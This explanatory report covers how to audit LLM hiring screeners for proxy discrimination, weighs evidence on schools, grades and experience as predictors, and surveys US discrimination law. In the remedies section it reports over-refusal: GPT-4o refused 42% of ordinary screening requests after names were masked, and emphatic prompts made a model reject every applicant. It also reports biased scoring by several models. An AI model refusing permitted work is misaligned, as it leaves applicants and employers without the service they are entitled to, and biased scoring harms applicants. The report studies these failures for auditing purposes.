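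The study also reduced seven levels of education to three, which put associate's and bachelor's degrees together. If men and women in an occupation differ in which of those degrees they hold, the method could count a reward for the higher degree, a real qualification, as direct discrimination. The 49 cases of direct discrimination are therefore probably an overestimate. For text résumés, it seems safer to add the direct and proxy effects and compare the sum with the qualification path. For Gemini and accountants, +5.25 and −6.21 add up to −0.96, which is more plausible.

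The photo results are easier to interpret, because a photo gives the model new information about the applicant's sex and race. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The most extreme case was InternVL2 with construction labourers, where men's total advantage rose from 0.07 points to 7.16. The generated photos might also have differed in hairstyle or glasses, so sex may not account for the whole increase.

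Apart from a few such cases, the total effects are small. The study applied no cutoff, so it doesn't show how many applicants would lose an interview. Its race results compare white applicants with everyone else combined, and may understate reactions to race because the researchers chose first names by sex and age only, leaving out distinctively Black first names as a separate signal. Yu and colleagues also haven't tested their method on a screener with a planted bias, which would show how accurately it recovers each path.

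### Regression and equally qualified applicants

Most auditors can start with something much simpler, which is to compare applicants who have the same qualifications. In the original example, if grades and schools are unrelated within each group, the selection rates are:

| Applicants | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a top grade | 56% | 52% | 4 points |
| Without one | 16% | 12% | 4 points |
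| Everyone | 36% | 28% | 8 points |

The 4-point gap among equally qualified applicants matches the proxy path. It would also include any direct effect, so the auditor needs a name swap to tell the two apart.

With several qualifications, few applicants match on all of them, so auditors use a regression that holds the qualifications constant. *Monocultural Biases*, for example, modelled each applicant's callback rate as follows:

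callback rate = race, sex and age + match with the job's title, degree and skills + occupation

In that experiment, every profile appeared with all eight combinations of race, sex and age, so qualifications couldn't differ between groups. Real applicants' qualifications do differ between groups, and the choice of what to hold constant can determine the result.

Leaving out a relevant qualification causes omitted-variable bias. In the analyst example, an auditor who ignored grades would attribute all 8 points to something other than qualifications. An auditor can sometimes tell the direction of the error without measuring the missing qualification. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American courts, describes a pay case in which women are known to be more skilled than men but the expert has no data on skill. If men still earn more than women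 with the same experience, the pay gap probably understates the discrimination.

### Controlling for a tainted variable

Adding more controls can hide proxy discrimination. In the analyst example, holding grades constant leaves a gap of 4 points, but holding both grades and school type constant leaves no gap. An employer could truthfully report that the screener treats applicants from both groups alike if they have the same grades and went to the same type of school. This wouldn't rule out proxy discrimination, because controlling for school type removes the gap that arises through school type, which is what the auditor wanted to measure.

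Jung (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, calls this included-variable bias. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) gives the general rule that controlling for something the cause affects can remove part of the effect. Such a control is appropriate for measuring a direct effect alone, so a regression that controls for every line of the application can show whether the screener reacts to group membership itself, but not whether it reacts to a proxy.

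American courts often have to decide whether a control is tainted, meaning that it may already reflect the discrimination at issue. According to the National Academies' manual, the court in *Moussouris v. Microsoft* (2018) accepted an analysis that left out two variables because gender bias might have affected them. In *Ottaviani v. State University of New York*, the court allowed academic rank as a control after the university showed that it hadn't discriminated in assigning ranks. Whether a variable is tainted can therefore depend on the employer.

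In a more recent case, Black employees of Bozzuto's, an American company, alleged discrimination in pay, promotion and dismissal. Their economist left job tenure out of his analysis because discriminatory dismissals would have shortened Black employees' tenures. In August 2025 a federal court in Connecticut allowed his testimony, as Expert Witness Profiler's *Economics Expert Allowed to Testify Despite Not Considering Job Tenure* (2025) reports. The court left the factfinder to decide how much weight the analysis deserved.

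A screener can also produce tainted variables itself. Many systems could mark communication and cultural fit separately, for example, before giving an overall score. If attending a private school raises the communication mark, controlling for that mark will hide that effect. An auditor should control for facts from the application, such as grades or certificates, and treat the screener's marks as results to explain.

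Jung proposes an alternative to choosing controls one by one. The analyst uses outcome data to estimate how well each decision would serve its legitimate purpose, controls for that estimate alone, and then tests how far unmeasured factors could change the result. Jung applied the method to 2.2 million police stops in New York City and found that standard tests could mislead. The method requires a clearly measurable objective. In hiring, that might be later job performance, but employers observe performance only for the people they hire.

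### What counts as equally qualified

In the US Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs. Black and white employees with the same education had the same right to transfer, so a comparison that held education constant would have shown no discrimination. But the diploma had no bearing on whether someone could do the jobs, and Black employees were less likely to have one, partly because of discrimination in schools. Comparing people equally able to do the work would have shown that the requirement disproportionately excluded Black employees.

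*Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) uses this case to argue that anyone measuring discrimination must define "equally qualified". It divides the gap between equally qualified people into direct discrimination, which a name swap can detect, and systemic discrimination, which works through features that earlier or parallel unfairness has shaped.

To measure both, they showed hiring managers three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs. Set A had distinctively white names and work experience typical of white applicants. Set B had distinctively Black names and the same pattern of experience as set A. Set C had Black names and less experience, with the reduction based on an earlier study of how often employers had turned away equally qualified Black applicants. Managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A for likelihood of hiring. The difference between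 sets A and B was small and not statistically significant, so nearly all of the gap came from experience. The gap appeared even though the researchers had told the managers how earlier discrimination had produced the difference in experience.

An auditor could run the same three sets through a screener, using the employer's own applicants to decide how experience or school type should vary. But systemic discrimination isn't the same as the proxy path. Entry-level experience may well help someone do the job. If it does, it belongs on the qualification path, even if past discrimination made it harder for Black applicants to get. Bohren and colleagues still count its effect as discrimination because they compare people who were equally qualified before employers turned some of them away.

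### Who decides which path a feature belongs to

The main objection to all these methods is that someone must first sort the features into qualifications and proxies, which is a value judgement. No calculation can determine whether it is fair to reward a diploma or two years of unbroken employment. Yu and colleagues accept this and describe their own sorting as one plausible choice among several. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) likewise lets the user decide which effects count as a business necessity.

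Researchers who study health inequalities reasonably reply that a visible judgement is better than a hidden one. Studies of unequal treatment usually count differences in clinical need as fair, or "allowable", according to *Estimation Strategies for Causal Decomposition Analysis with Allowability Specifications* (2026). *Meaningful causal decompositions in health equity research* (2019) shows that several established statistical methods already imply particular choices about what is allowable. An auditor who reports a raw gap counts no difference in qualifications as a fair explanation, while one who runs a regression that controls for the whole application counts every difference in it as fair. Both have made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing.

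The sorting also doesn't determine how much weight a real qualification should get. In the analyst example, a top grade raises the chance of passing by 40 points. If people with that grade were only 20 points more likely to do the job well, the difference in grades would justify a gap of 2 points, and the screener's overweighting of mathematics would produce the other 2. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* therefore requires a permitted path to have the same effect on the prediction as on the true outcome. *Mind the Gap* (2024) adds that a cutoff can turn a small difference in predicted performance into a large difference in decisions. It distinguishes weak business necessity, which doesn't allow the cutoff to widen the gap, from strong business necessity, which does.

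The reply about visibility holds only if the auditor publishes how it sorted qualifications from proxies and tries reasonable alternatives. A report that only attributes "4 points to qualifications" can sound more objective than it is. In the version of the example where private schools raise grades, the proxy path is either 4 or 8 points, depending on the rule. If the auditor publishes both figures, the employer and its critics can see that they disagree about whether a grade earned at a private school should count as a qualification, and argue about that instead of the arithmetic.

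## Judging whether a preference is justified and testing alternatives

In the analyst example, a top grade in mathematics counted as a qualification and private schooling as a proxy. An employer could object that private schooling is a qualification too, because it may indicate abilities that grades don't measure. If so, private-school applicants should perform better in the job than state-school applicants who have the same grades and do equally well in any tests or interviews.

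### Experience and grades as predictors

Psychologists rate a selection method by its validity, the correlation between people's results on it and their job performance. A validity of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The table gives estimates from *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). The last column shows how much higher White people score than Black people on each measure, on average, in standard deviations.

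| Selection method | Validity | White–Black difference |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Work sample test | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Years of job experience | 0.07 | 0.49 |

Years of experience separate Black and White applicants almost as much as a job knowledge test does, but they predict very little. Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the criterion-related validity of prehire work experience*, combined 81 samples and found a correlation of 0.06 with job performance and none with staff turnover. The correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.07, for experience in a relevant job or occupation, though experience mattered somewhat more when people had just started.

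These figures cover only people whom employers hired, and presumably few of them fell far short of the required experience. So the research doesn't show that a beginner could do a job that requires five years of experience. It does weaken the case for preferring twelve years to ten, and therefore for marking a candidate down for a two-year career gap just because it lowers the total.

Grades are more useful. *Making the grade?* (Van Iddekinge, Arnold and colleagues, 2024) found that they had a validity of 0.21 overall, and between 0.3 and 0.5 for courses closely related to the job. Grades also predicted performance better when all the applicants came from one university. This suggests that the same grade can mean different things at different institutions, which is a serious argument for looking at where an applicant studied.

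A university's rank seems to matter a little. NYSSCPA's *Workers From Elite Schools Perform Better, But Only Slightly* (2020) reports on an NZ Herald article in which researchers describe following 28,339 students from 294 universities in 79 countries. The students spent two months in virtual teams on consulting projects for real companies. Those from elite universities performed only slightly better, and graduates of such universities tend to cost more to employ.

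### Private schools and university results

For secondary schools, the best evidence comes from English universities. *Differences in degree outcomes* (2014), a report by HEFCE, the council that then funded those universities, followed 132,000 students who started degrees in 2007–08. State-school students tended to get better degrees than independent-school students with the same A-level grades. The analysis allowed for differences between universities, so tougher universities don't explain the result.

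HEFCE repeated the exercise for 2013–14 graduates but published the two headline percentages the wrong way round. *HEFCE's Blunder* (Smithers, 2015) reproduces the corrected table, part of which appears below. A good degree means a first or an upper second, the top two classes.

| A-level grades | Independent school, good degree | State school, good degree |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 93% | 93% |
| AAB | 86% | 90% |
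| ABB | 80% | 87% |
| BBB | 75% | 83% |
| CCC | 63% | 70% |
| All graduates, including other qualifications | 82% | 73% |

The last row reverses because 34% of independent-school students entered with at least three A grades, compared with 10% of state-school students. Between AAB and CCC, the state-school advantage is nearly 6 points after adjusting for grades, since about 85% of state-school students would have got good degrees if they had had the independent-school students' mix of grades. Smithers argues that the advantage at equal grades is slight, citing 83% against 80%, but those figures pool all the grades in the band, and state-school students within it had lower ones. Smithers is right that independent-school students do better overall, but a screener that has the grades already gives them credit for that.

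Other studies mostly agree. The Conversation's *GCSE attainment crucial for widening participation in higher education* reports that pupils from selective independent schools were 10.3 points less likely to get a good degree than similar pupils from non-selective community schools. However, Tes' *State pupils don't outperform private peers at university* (2011) reports no discernible difference among Cambridge students. That fits the table if nearly all Cambridge students arrived with top grades.

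The reason for the difference matters to an employer. Times Higher Education's *Cambridge study details state school students' 'advantage' over private school peers* (2015) reports two possible explanations from researchers at Cambridge Assessment, the university's exam board. Better teaching may lift private-school pupils' grades above their underlying potential, or wealthier students may have less incentive to work hard at university. If the first is right, a state-school pupil's grade would indicate more ability than the same grade from a private school, while the second might have no bearing on a job. Independent schools objected that the study left out four-year courses such as medicine, and so excluded some of their strongest pupils.

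On academic merit, a private-school bonus favours the wrong university applicants among those with middling grades and has no support among those with top grades. The two trainee analysts already have degrees, so these studies don't show that the state-school applicant would be better at the job. But they make it hard to argue that a private school indicates academic ability not reflected in the grades.

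A feature can predict results and still be unfair to use. Among students with BBB at A-level in HEFCE's data, 72% of White students got good degrees, compared with 56% of Asian and 53% of Black students. Students from wealthier postcodes also did better than others with the same grades. An employer that rewarded every predictive feature would therefore reward being White and living in a wealthy area. The degree results may also be biased, if universities treated some of these students worse.

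### Private high schools and elite American colleges

*Diversifying Society's Leaders?* (Chetty, Deming and Friedman, 2023) linked American admissions records to test scores and tax data. It focused on twelve "Ivy-Plus" colleges: the Ivy League, Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford. These colleges admitted applicants from non-religious private high schools at twice the rate of applicants from public high schools in affluent areas with the same test scores, demographics and parental income. The comparison left out children of alumni.

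The private-school applicants' advantage came from non-academic ratings, which cover things like activities and leadership and depend partly on recommendation letters. Their academic ratings were no higher. After adjusting for the college people attended, high non-academic ratings didn't predict reaching the top 1% of earners, attending an elite graduate school or working at a prestigious firm, but high academic ratings predicted all three. People with high academic ratings were 7.3 percentage points more likely to work at a prestigious firm, from a base of 22.4%.

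Chetty and colleagues tested the ratings rather than private schooling itself, and a college may value a good orchestra for its own sake. But an employer that favours private schools for the "leadership" they produce is relying on the kind of credential that did not predict career success in their study.

### The case for the signal and the human baseline

The best argument for using a school or former employer as a signal is that it takes no effort to read and another institution has already assessed the person. A demanding school or company may also teach things that grades don't record. When there are hundreds of applicants and little other information, even a weak signal could improve a shortlist.

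Its value shrinks once the employer has relevant grades or a work sample. "Private school" is also a crude label. Wonkhe's *Some private schools are more equal than others* finds that, within one association of leading private schools, 15% of leavers from the wealthiest day schools went to Oxford or Cambridge, against 1.7% from the least wealthy. The validity figures above concern the amount and type of experience, so a preference for famous employers needs separate evidence.

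An employer that abandons a screener usually goes back to human judgement, which has the same weakness. In a study of hiring at elite professional service firms, Rivera found that employers valued the prestige of an education over its content (abstract quoted in TaxProf Blog, 2011). They credited people admitted to top-five universities with "superior cognitive, cultural, and moral qualities", regardless of how they performed there.

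The Ivy-Plus colleges' twofold preference is also far larger than the strongest decision-only preference Nghiem and colleagues found in a language model. That preference would lower a 30% chance of admission to 26%. The comparison is rough, because real applications named the school and included its recommendation letters. Still, an auditor should have recruiters judge a sample of the applications the screener judges. A screener with half the recruiters' preference for private schools may be an improvement, unless so many employers use it that the same applicants are rejected everywhere.

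### Hiding the school

To test an alternative, the auditor runs the same applications through the old and new versions of the screener and compares the group gap and accuracy of each. Few employers know how rejected applicants would have performed, so experts can instead measure accuracy with pairs they pick themselves, some in which one applicant is clearly stronger and others in which neither is clearly stronger. The second kind is worth including because *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* found that models don't reliably abstain when candidates are equally qualified.

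Hiding the school would eliminate the gap in the invented pool, where the groups differ only in school. For real screeners, the evidence on hiding names is better than the evidence on hiding schools. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models scored 60 Japanese-format résumés under twelve pairs of names. Women's names raised scores by an average of 0.16 points out of 10, and removing the names eliminated nearly all of that advantage.

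Replacing each name with a placeholder also set off GPT-4o's safety filter, and the model refused 42% of the requests. If an employer's system treated refusals as rejections, the remedy would do far more harm than the original bias. Names are an easy case because they have no bearing on the job. Hiding a university might reduce accuracy, since knowing where a grade was earned can help to interpret it.

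Another risk is that the screener can start to rely on something else, such as CV length. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited their own tool, which suggests an order for reading CVs on a Dutch platform for academic jobs. It removes names and addresses but keeps institutions because they help it judge relevance. The researchers tested it on 300 synthetic CVs and found that the model that wrote them had given stronger candidates longer CVs. Sorting by length alone put the 75 best candidates first.

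The researchers then generated new CVs of a common length. In these, a count of the publication venues named in the job posting separated strong from weak candidates almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.93, up from 0.77. They concluded that "controlling one proxy promotes the next." These were proxies for quality in invented CVs, so the parallel with protected groups is loose. But if a private school is removed from a CV, a screener might give more weight to rowing or an unpaid internship, so the auditor should repeat the swap tests on the remaining details.

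The more ambitious remedy is to redact everything that reveals the school or the group, but some of the details that revealed ethnicity in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, such as languages, can be real qualifications. An employer should check accuracy after each deletion and stop when the screener can no longer identify the stronger applicants.

### Telling the model to ignore it

Instructing the model to ignore a trait is the easiest remedy and probably the least reliable. Hoffstedde and colleagues told their models to disregard the candidate's name and gender, which made no meaningful difference overall. The preference for women shrank by about a quarter in GPT-4o but grew in Llama 3.3, where it became statistically significant.

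Instructions can also backfire. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) tried several on Gemma and LLaMA models that favoured White applicants. In its hiring test, two of the prompts more than doubled the racial bias. More emphatic prompts made the model reject everyone. This closed the gap between groups, so an auditor who measured only the gap would have counted it as a success.

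When Glazko and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to value inclusion, it ranked the disability-enhanced CV first more than twice as often as without the instructions. But Karvonen and Marks found that simple anti-bias prompts that had worked in controlled tests failed once the tests included realistic details about the employer. Neutralising race inside the model worked better but requires access to the model's internals.

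None of these studies tested an instruction to ignore a school. A school usually appears on a single line, but so does a name, so that is no reason to expect a model to ignore a school more easily. Hiding the line is safer than asking the model to disregard it.

### Scoring against listed criteria

Structured interviews predict performance much better than unstructured ones, which suggests giving a screener a fixed list of job criteria too, although a model may not apply the list as a trained interviewer would. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that models tend to give similar marks on every criterion even when the work is weaker on some. A famous school could therefore raise an applicant's marks for unrelated skills. Scoring each criterion separately can reduce the problem, but it costs more.

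Giving models scoring criteria doesn't stop them from responding to style either. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models scoring interview answers with a five-point rubric still penalised cautious phrasing. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) proposes having the model assess merit separately from an irrelevant signal, which in that paper is the applicant's enthusiasm for AI. An employer could try the same with schools by having the model score skills from a copy of the application that omits the school.

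The list can also contain a proxy. If it gives points for every year of experience, the screener will consistently apply a weak predictor on which racial groups differ widely. Each criterion needs the same evidence as the preference it replaces.

### Judging grades in context

Some universities consider the school at which an applicant earned a grade. HEFCE's evidence for doing so is mixed. HEFCE reports that students whose grades beat their school's average did better at university than others with the same grades, but also that the school's average made no difference: 79% of students with AAB got good degrees whether their school was in the top or bottom fifth. The first finding may partly reflect school type, since schools with high averages are often independent. A small allowance for state schooling therefore has more support than one based on a school's average, and neither has much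 support for applicants with straight As.

The effect on group gaps depends on who attends private schools. In the United States, the allowance would probably help Black and Hispanic applicants relative to White ones. In England, where minority ethnic pupils appear slightly more likely to attend private schools, it might not help minority applicants as a whole, or might even disadvantage them slightly. The allowance would also penalise a pupil on a full bursary and reward a rich one at a good state school. Smithers accepts that some state-school applicants are better than their grades but sees no basis for a general rule. Two British tests designed to measure potential were worse predictors than A-levels.

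### Choosing another model

Models differ enough that switching to another is worth testing. In Hoffstedde and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had the strongest preference for women before any remedy was applied, while Llama 3.3's preference was not significant. But a model that treats names equally may still favour prestigious colleges. Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache, citing Iso and colleagues, note that this preference can persist after developers have reduced demographic bias, so the choice of model should depend on the results of swapping schools as well as names.

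A purpose-built model is another option. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, July 2025) compared nine general models with Match Score, a model trained on hiring data, using about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The table shows five of the ten models. Accuracy is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.50.

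| Model | Accuracy | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest by race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Match Score looks much better on every measure, but it belongs to Eightfold, where all the researchers work. They also used Eightfold's data, and counted a candidate as successful if they reached an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. If recruiters saw the Match Score when they made those decisions, it helped produce the outcomes it was then tested on predicting. Even if they didn't, Match Score was trained on hiring records, while the general models were given no examples.

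To calculate the impact ratios, the study counted applicants as passing if they scored at or above each model's own median. Match Score passed 64% of women and 60% of men, and Llama 4 Maverick passed 52% of women and 56% of men. Generous cutoffs tend to raise the ratio, so these figures are weak evidence about an employer that interviews one applicant in ten. GPT-4o's 0.77 is for Native American applicants, while its ratios for Black and Hispanic applicants were 0.86 and 0.94. The study also didn't compare equally qualified applicants, so some of the gaps could reflect differences in qualifications.

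The results for the general models are more informative, since Eightfold wasn't selling them. The models were given résumés without names or locations, a list of six criteria and an instruction not to judge protected characteristics. Substantial racial gaps remained despite all three remedies. One of the six criteria was length of experience, which may have contributed to the gaps. The gaps also varied widely between models of almost equal accuracy, so an employer may be able to reduce a gap by switching models without making worse selections. A specialised model should be tested in the same way, on the employer's own applicants and with an auditor who doesn't work for the vendor.

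### Retesting

An auditor who tries several remedies and keeps the one that performs best will tend to overestimate its effect. Suppose six remedies have no effect, and the auditor tests each on a different round of 600 applicants from group A and 400 from group B. If the true gap in selection rates is 8 percentage points, the best of the six will show a gap of between 4 and 5 points on average, by chance alone. The auditor should therefore remeasure each group's selection rate and the screener's accuracy, and repeat the swap tests on the features that mattered, using applicants whose data did not inform the choice of remedy.

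The employer should repeat these tests after every change to the model or prompt, even a small one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a review of scoring rubrics, cites evidence that minor changes in wording shifted models' safety judgments even when the behaviour being judged was the same. Vendors can also update a model without changing its name, so the employer should use a fixed version where possible and otherwise regularly rerun a standard set of applications.

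A new model can change who passes even if it ranks applicants in the same order. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) found that models differ in how strictly they score and how widely their scores vary. If an employer keeps its cutoff at 80, a stricter model will pass fewer applicants, and the impact ratio may fall even if the preference for private schools hasn't changed. The auditor should compare the two models at the same overall pass rate to see whether the preference has changed, and then at the cutoff the employer will use.

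Cost is rarely a good reason to skip a retest. Anzenberg and colleagues estimated that scoring 1,000 résumé-job pairs cost between $0.80 and $21, depending on the model. A swap test with 1,000 pairs of applications needs 2,000 scores, so it would cost at most about $42 at those prices.

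## What discrimination law says about proxies

Discrimination law rarely forbids a proxy outright. An employer can usually prefer private schools unless the preference puts a protected group at a disadvantage that the employer can't justify. The United States, Britain and the European Union take roughly this approach, though they differ in who has to prove what. The American government has largely stopped enforcing its version.

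### The three-step test in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The rule for neutral-looking requirements comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Until 1965, Duke Power let Black employees at its Dan River plant work only in the Labor Department, where every job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the operating departments. When it dropped that policy, it applied the diploma requirement described earlier to transfers out of the department. On the day Title VII took effect, it also added two aptitude tests for new employees. The lower courts found no racial purpose in these requirements, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither had a significant relationship to success in the jobs.

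Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. A case that gets as far as trial has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that would meet its needs with less disparate impact.

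In the invented pool of 1,000 applicants, the stronger preference for private schools produced adverse impact, so a rejected applicant from group B would have good evidence for the first step. The applicant would also have to trace the gap to a particular practice. Rerunning the applications with the schools hidden would establish the link, because the gap would disappear, but an applicant can rarely do this without a court order for access to the screener. Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its parts can't be separated for analysis, so a vendor gains little by arguing that nobody can tell which features raise its model's scores.

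The first step would be harder with national attendance figures, since even a strong preference for private schools left every racial group's ratio above 0.8. A ratio above 0.8 wouldn't automatically defeat a claim, because the four-fifths rule isn't part of Title VII.

An employer can't excuse a screener's unequal results by pointing out that recruiters later corrected the balance. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones, but the Supreme Court still allowed Black candidates who had failed an initial test to challenge it.

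At the second step, the employer has to show that private schooling is related to the analyst's job. In *Griggs*, white employees without diplomas who were hired before the requirement had continued to do their jobs satisfactorily and win promotions. An employer that already has analysts from state schools can compare them with their colleagues, and if they do as well, the preference is hard to defend. At the third step, the obvious alternative is the same screener with the school hidden, provided it selects equally good applicants.

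Other federal laws have different rules. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer can defend a practice as based on a reasonable factor other than age, and the plaintiff can't defeat that defence merely by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids selection criteria that tend to screen out disabled people unless they are job-related and consistent with business necessity. It also covers criteria that screen out a single disabled person, so an applicant with a career gap due to illness might not need group statistics.

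University applicants have less protection. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers institutions that receive federal money, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private individuals have had to prove intent to win a race claim under it. In December 2025 the Justice Department also removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations.

### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, it directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The EEOC had already published guidance on assessing AI hiring tools for adverse impact, but later deleted it.

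The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) went further in June, arguing that employers who fear liability for unequal outcomes will make decisions by race, which the Constitution doesn't allow the government to encourage. The Office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. The applicant would have to prove that the practice itself, rather than outside factors, caused the gap. The employer would only have to show that the practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. Any alternative would have to work just as well, taking cost into account.

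A private-school preference would have a good chance of surviving under this reading. The Office treats high-school graduation requirements and SAT scores as presumptively job-related. It doesn't mention private schooling, but an employer could probably offer a plausible link to the job, such as confidence with clients, without having to prove it.

This reading of *Griggs* is hard to support, because the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement in that case even though it accepted that there was no discriminatory intent. The Office replies that Duke Power's history carried a serious risk of intentional discrimination. It also relies on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court interpreted the Voting Rights Act similarly. The current Court could take the same approach to hiring, but until it does, the opinion doesn't bind judges.

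The opinion also doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out, and it doesn't address age discrimination. Applicants can still sue, but they can't expect the EEOC to investigate a disparate-impact claim or bring one for them. The law firm Seyfarth gives employers the same warning in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The EEOC can still pursue direct discrimination, as it did against iTutorGroup, whose hiring software asked for dates of birth and automatically rejected women aged 55 or older. The case settled in 2023.

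The EEOC has since moved to withdraw other policies that bear on proxies. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by arrest or conviction record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In July it voted 2–1 to propose ending employers' reports on the demographic makeup of their workforce. Seyfarth notes that the reports remain mandatory until the agency issues a final rule.

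### State and city rules

States and cities have moved in several directions. The table shows the main rules for automated hiring as of early December 2026.

| Place | Main rule | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Independent bias audit within a year before use, with published results | Enforced since 5 July 2023 |
| California | Discrimination rules cover automated systems and proxies | 1 October 2025 |
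| Illinois | No AI with a discriminatory effect, and no ZIP codes as proxies | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Use of AI is no defence to a discrimination claim | 1 October 2026 |
| Colorado | Disclosure, correction of data and human review | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois has the most explicit rule on a particular proxy, as its Human Rights Act now forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups in recruitment and hiring. The Act also forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and requires them to tell people when they use AI for these decisions. The ZIP code ban doesn't mention schools, but the rule on discriminatory effects could cover a preference for certain schools. It is less clear whether an employer breaks the ZIP code rule if its screener reads an address and happens to favour some areas.

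California's civil rights regulations define a proxy as a characteristic or category "closely correlated with a basis protected by the Act". An employer can't use an automated system, or a selection criterion that works as a proxy, if it discriminates unlawfully. The regulations don't specify how close the correlation must be. School type is only a weak clue to an applicant's group in the invented pool, so the two sides in a dispute could easily disagree about whether the correlation is close enough.

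Under the regulations, whether an employer tested for bias is also relevant to a claim. A court can consider how recent and thorough the tests were and how the employer responded to the results. An auditor's report could therefore help or hurt an employer's case, depending on whether the employer fixed any problems the auditor found. Employers must keep data from automated systems for four years. From 1 January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require businesses to give notices about automated decisions on jobs and education.

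New York City's Local Law 144 requires the best-known bias audit, but its scope is narrow. An independent auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't require the auditor to examine age or disability, test individual features, or find out why a gap exists. It also sets no minimum ratio. In the invented pool, the employer could comply by publishing the ratio of 0.75 and keep using the screener, without anyone discovering that it scores applicants higher for attending private school. State and federal discrimination law would still apply.

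Enforcement has been weak too. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller criticised the city's enforcement. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

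Colorado had planned the broadest American law on AI discrimination, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems every year. On 14 May 2026, before that law took effect, the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops both duties but keeps requirements for disclosure and records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

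Under the new law, a rejected applicant can correct inaccurate personal data and, in some cases, ask a person to reconsider the decision. These rights would do little about a screener's preference for certain schools, because the school's name is usually accurate. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, as the privacy group EPIC notes, although applicants can still sue under ordinary discrimination law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the new law beyond 1 January.

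According to Mills, Connecticut's SB 5 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there can't defend itself by saying that the screener made the decision.

### Mobley v. Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is probably the most important American case on automated screening, but no court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminated. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* lists the plaintiffs as Derek Mobley, Jill Hughes, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha and FaithLinh Rowe. They allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

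An early ruling in the Workday case mattered to every vendor because it wasn't obvious that applicants could sue Workday when its customers were doing the hiring. The judge allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as its customers' agent, since, as the law firm Akin explains, it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates. On 16 May 2025 the judge also gave preliminary approval to a collective action on age, which people aged 40 and over can join if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

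In January 2026 Workday argued in *Mobley v. Workday* that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts agree, HR Dive reports, but the California district court hearing the case had rejected that position in 2017. The judge ruled on parts of the complaint on 6 March. Bussing, an employment lawyer, writes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the ruling changed little.

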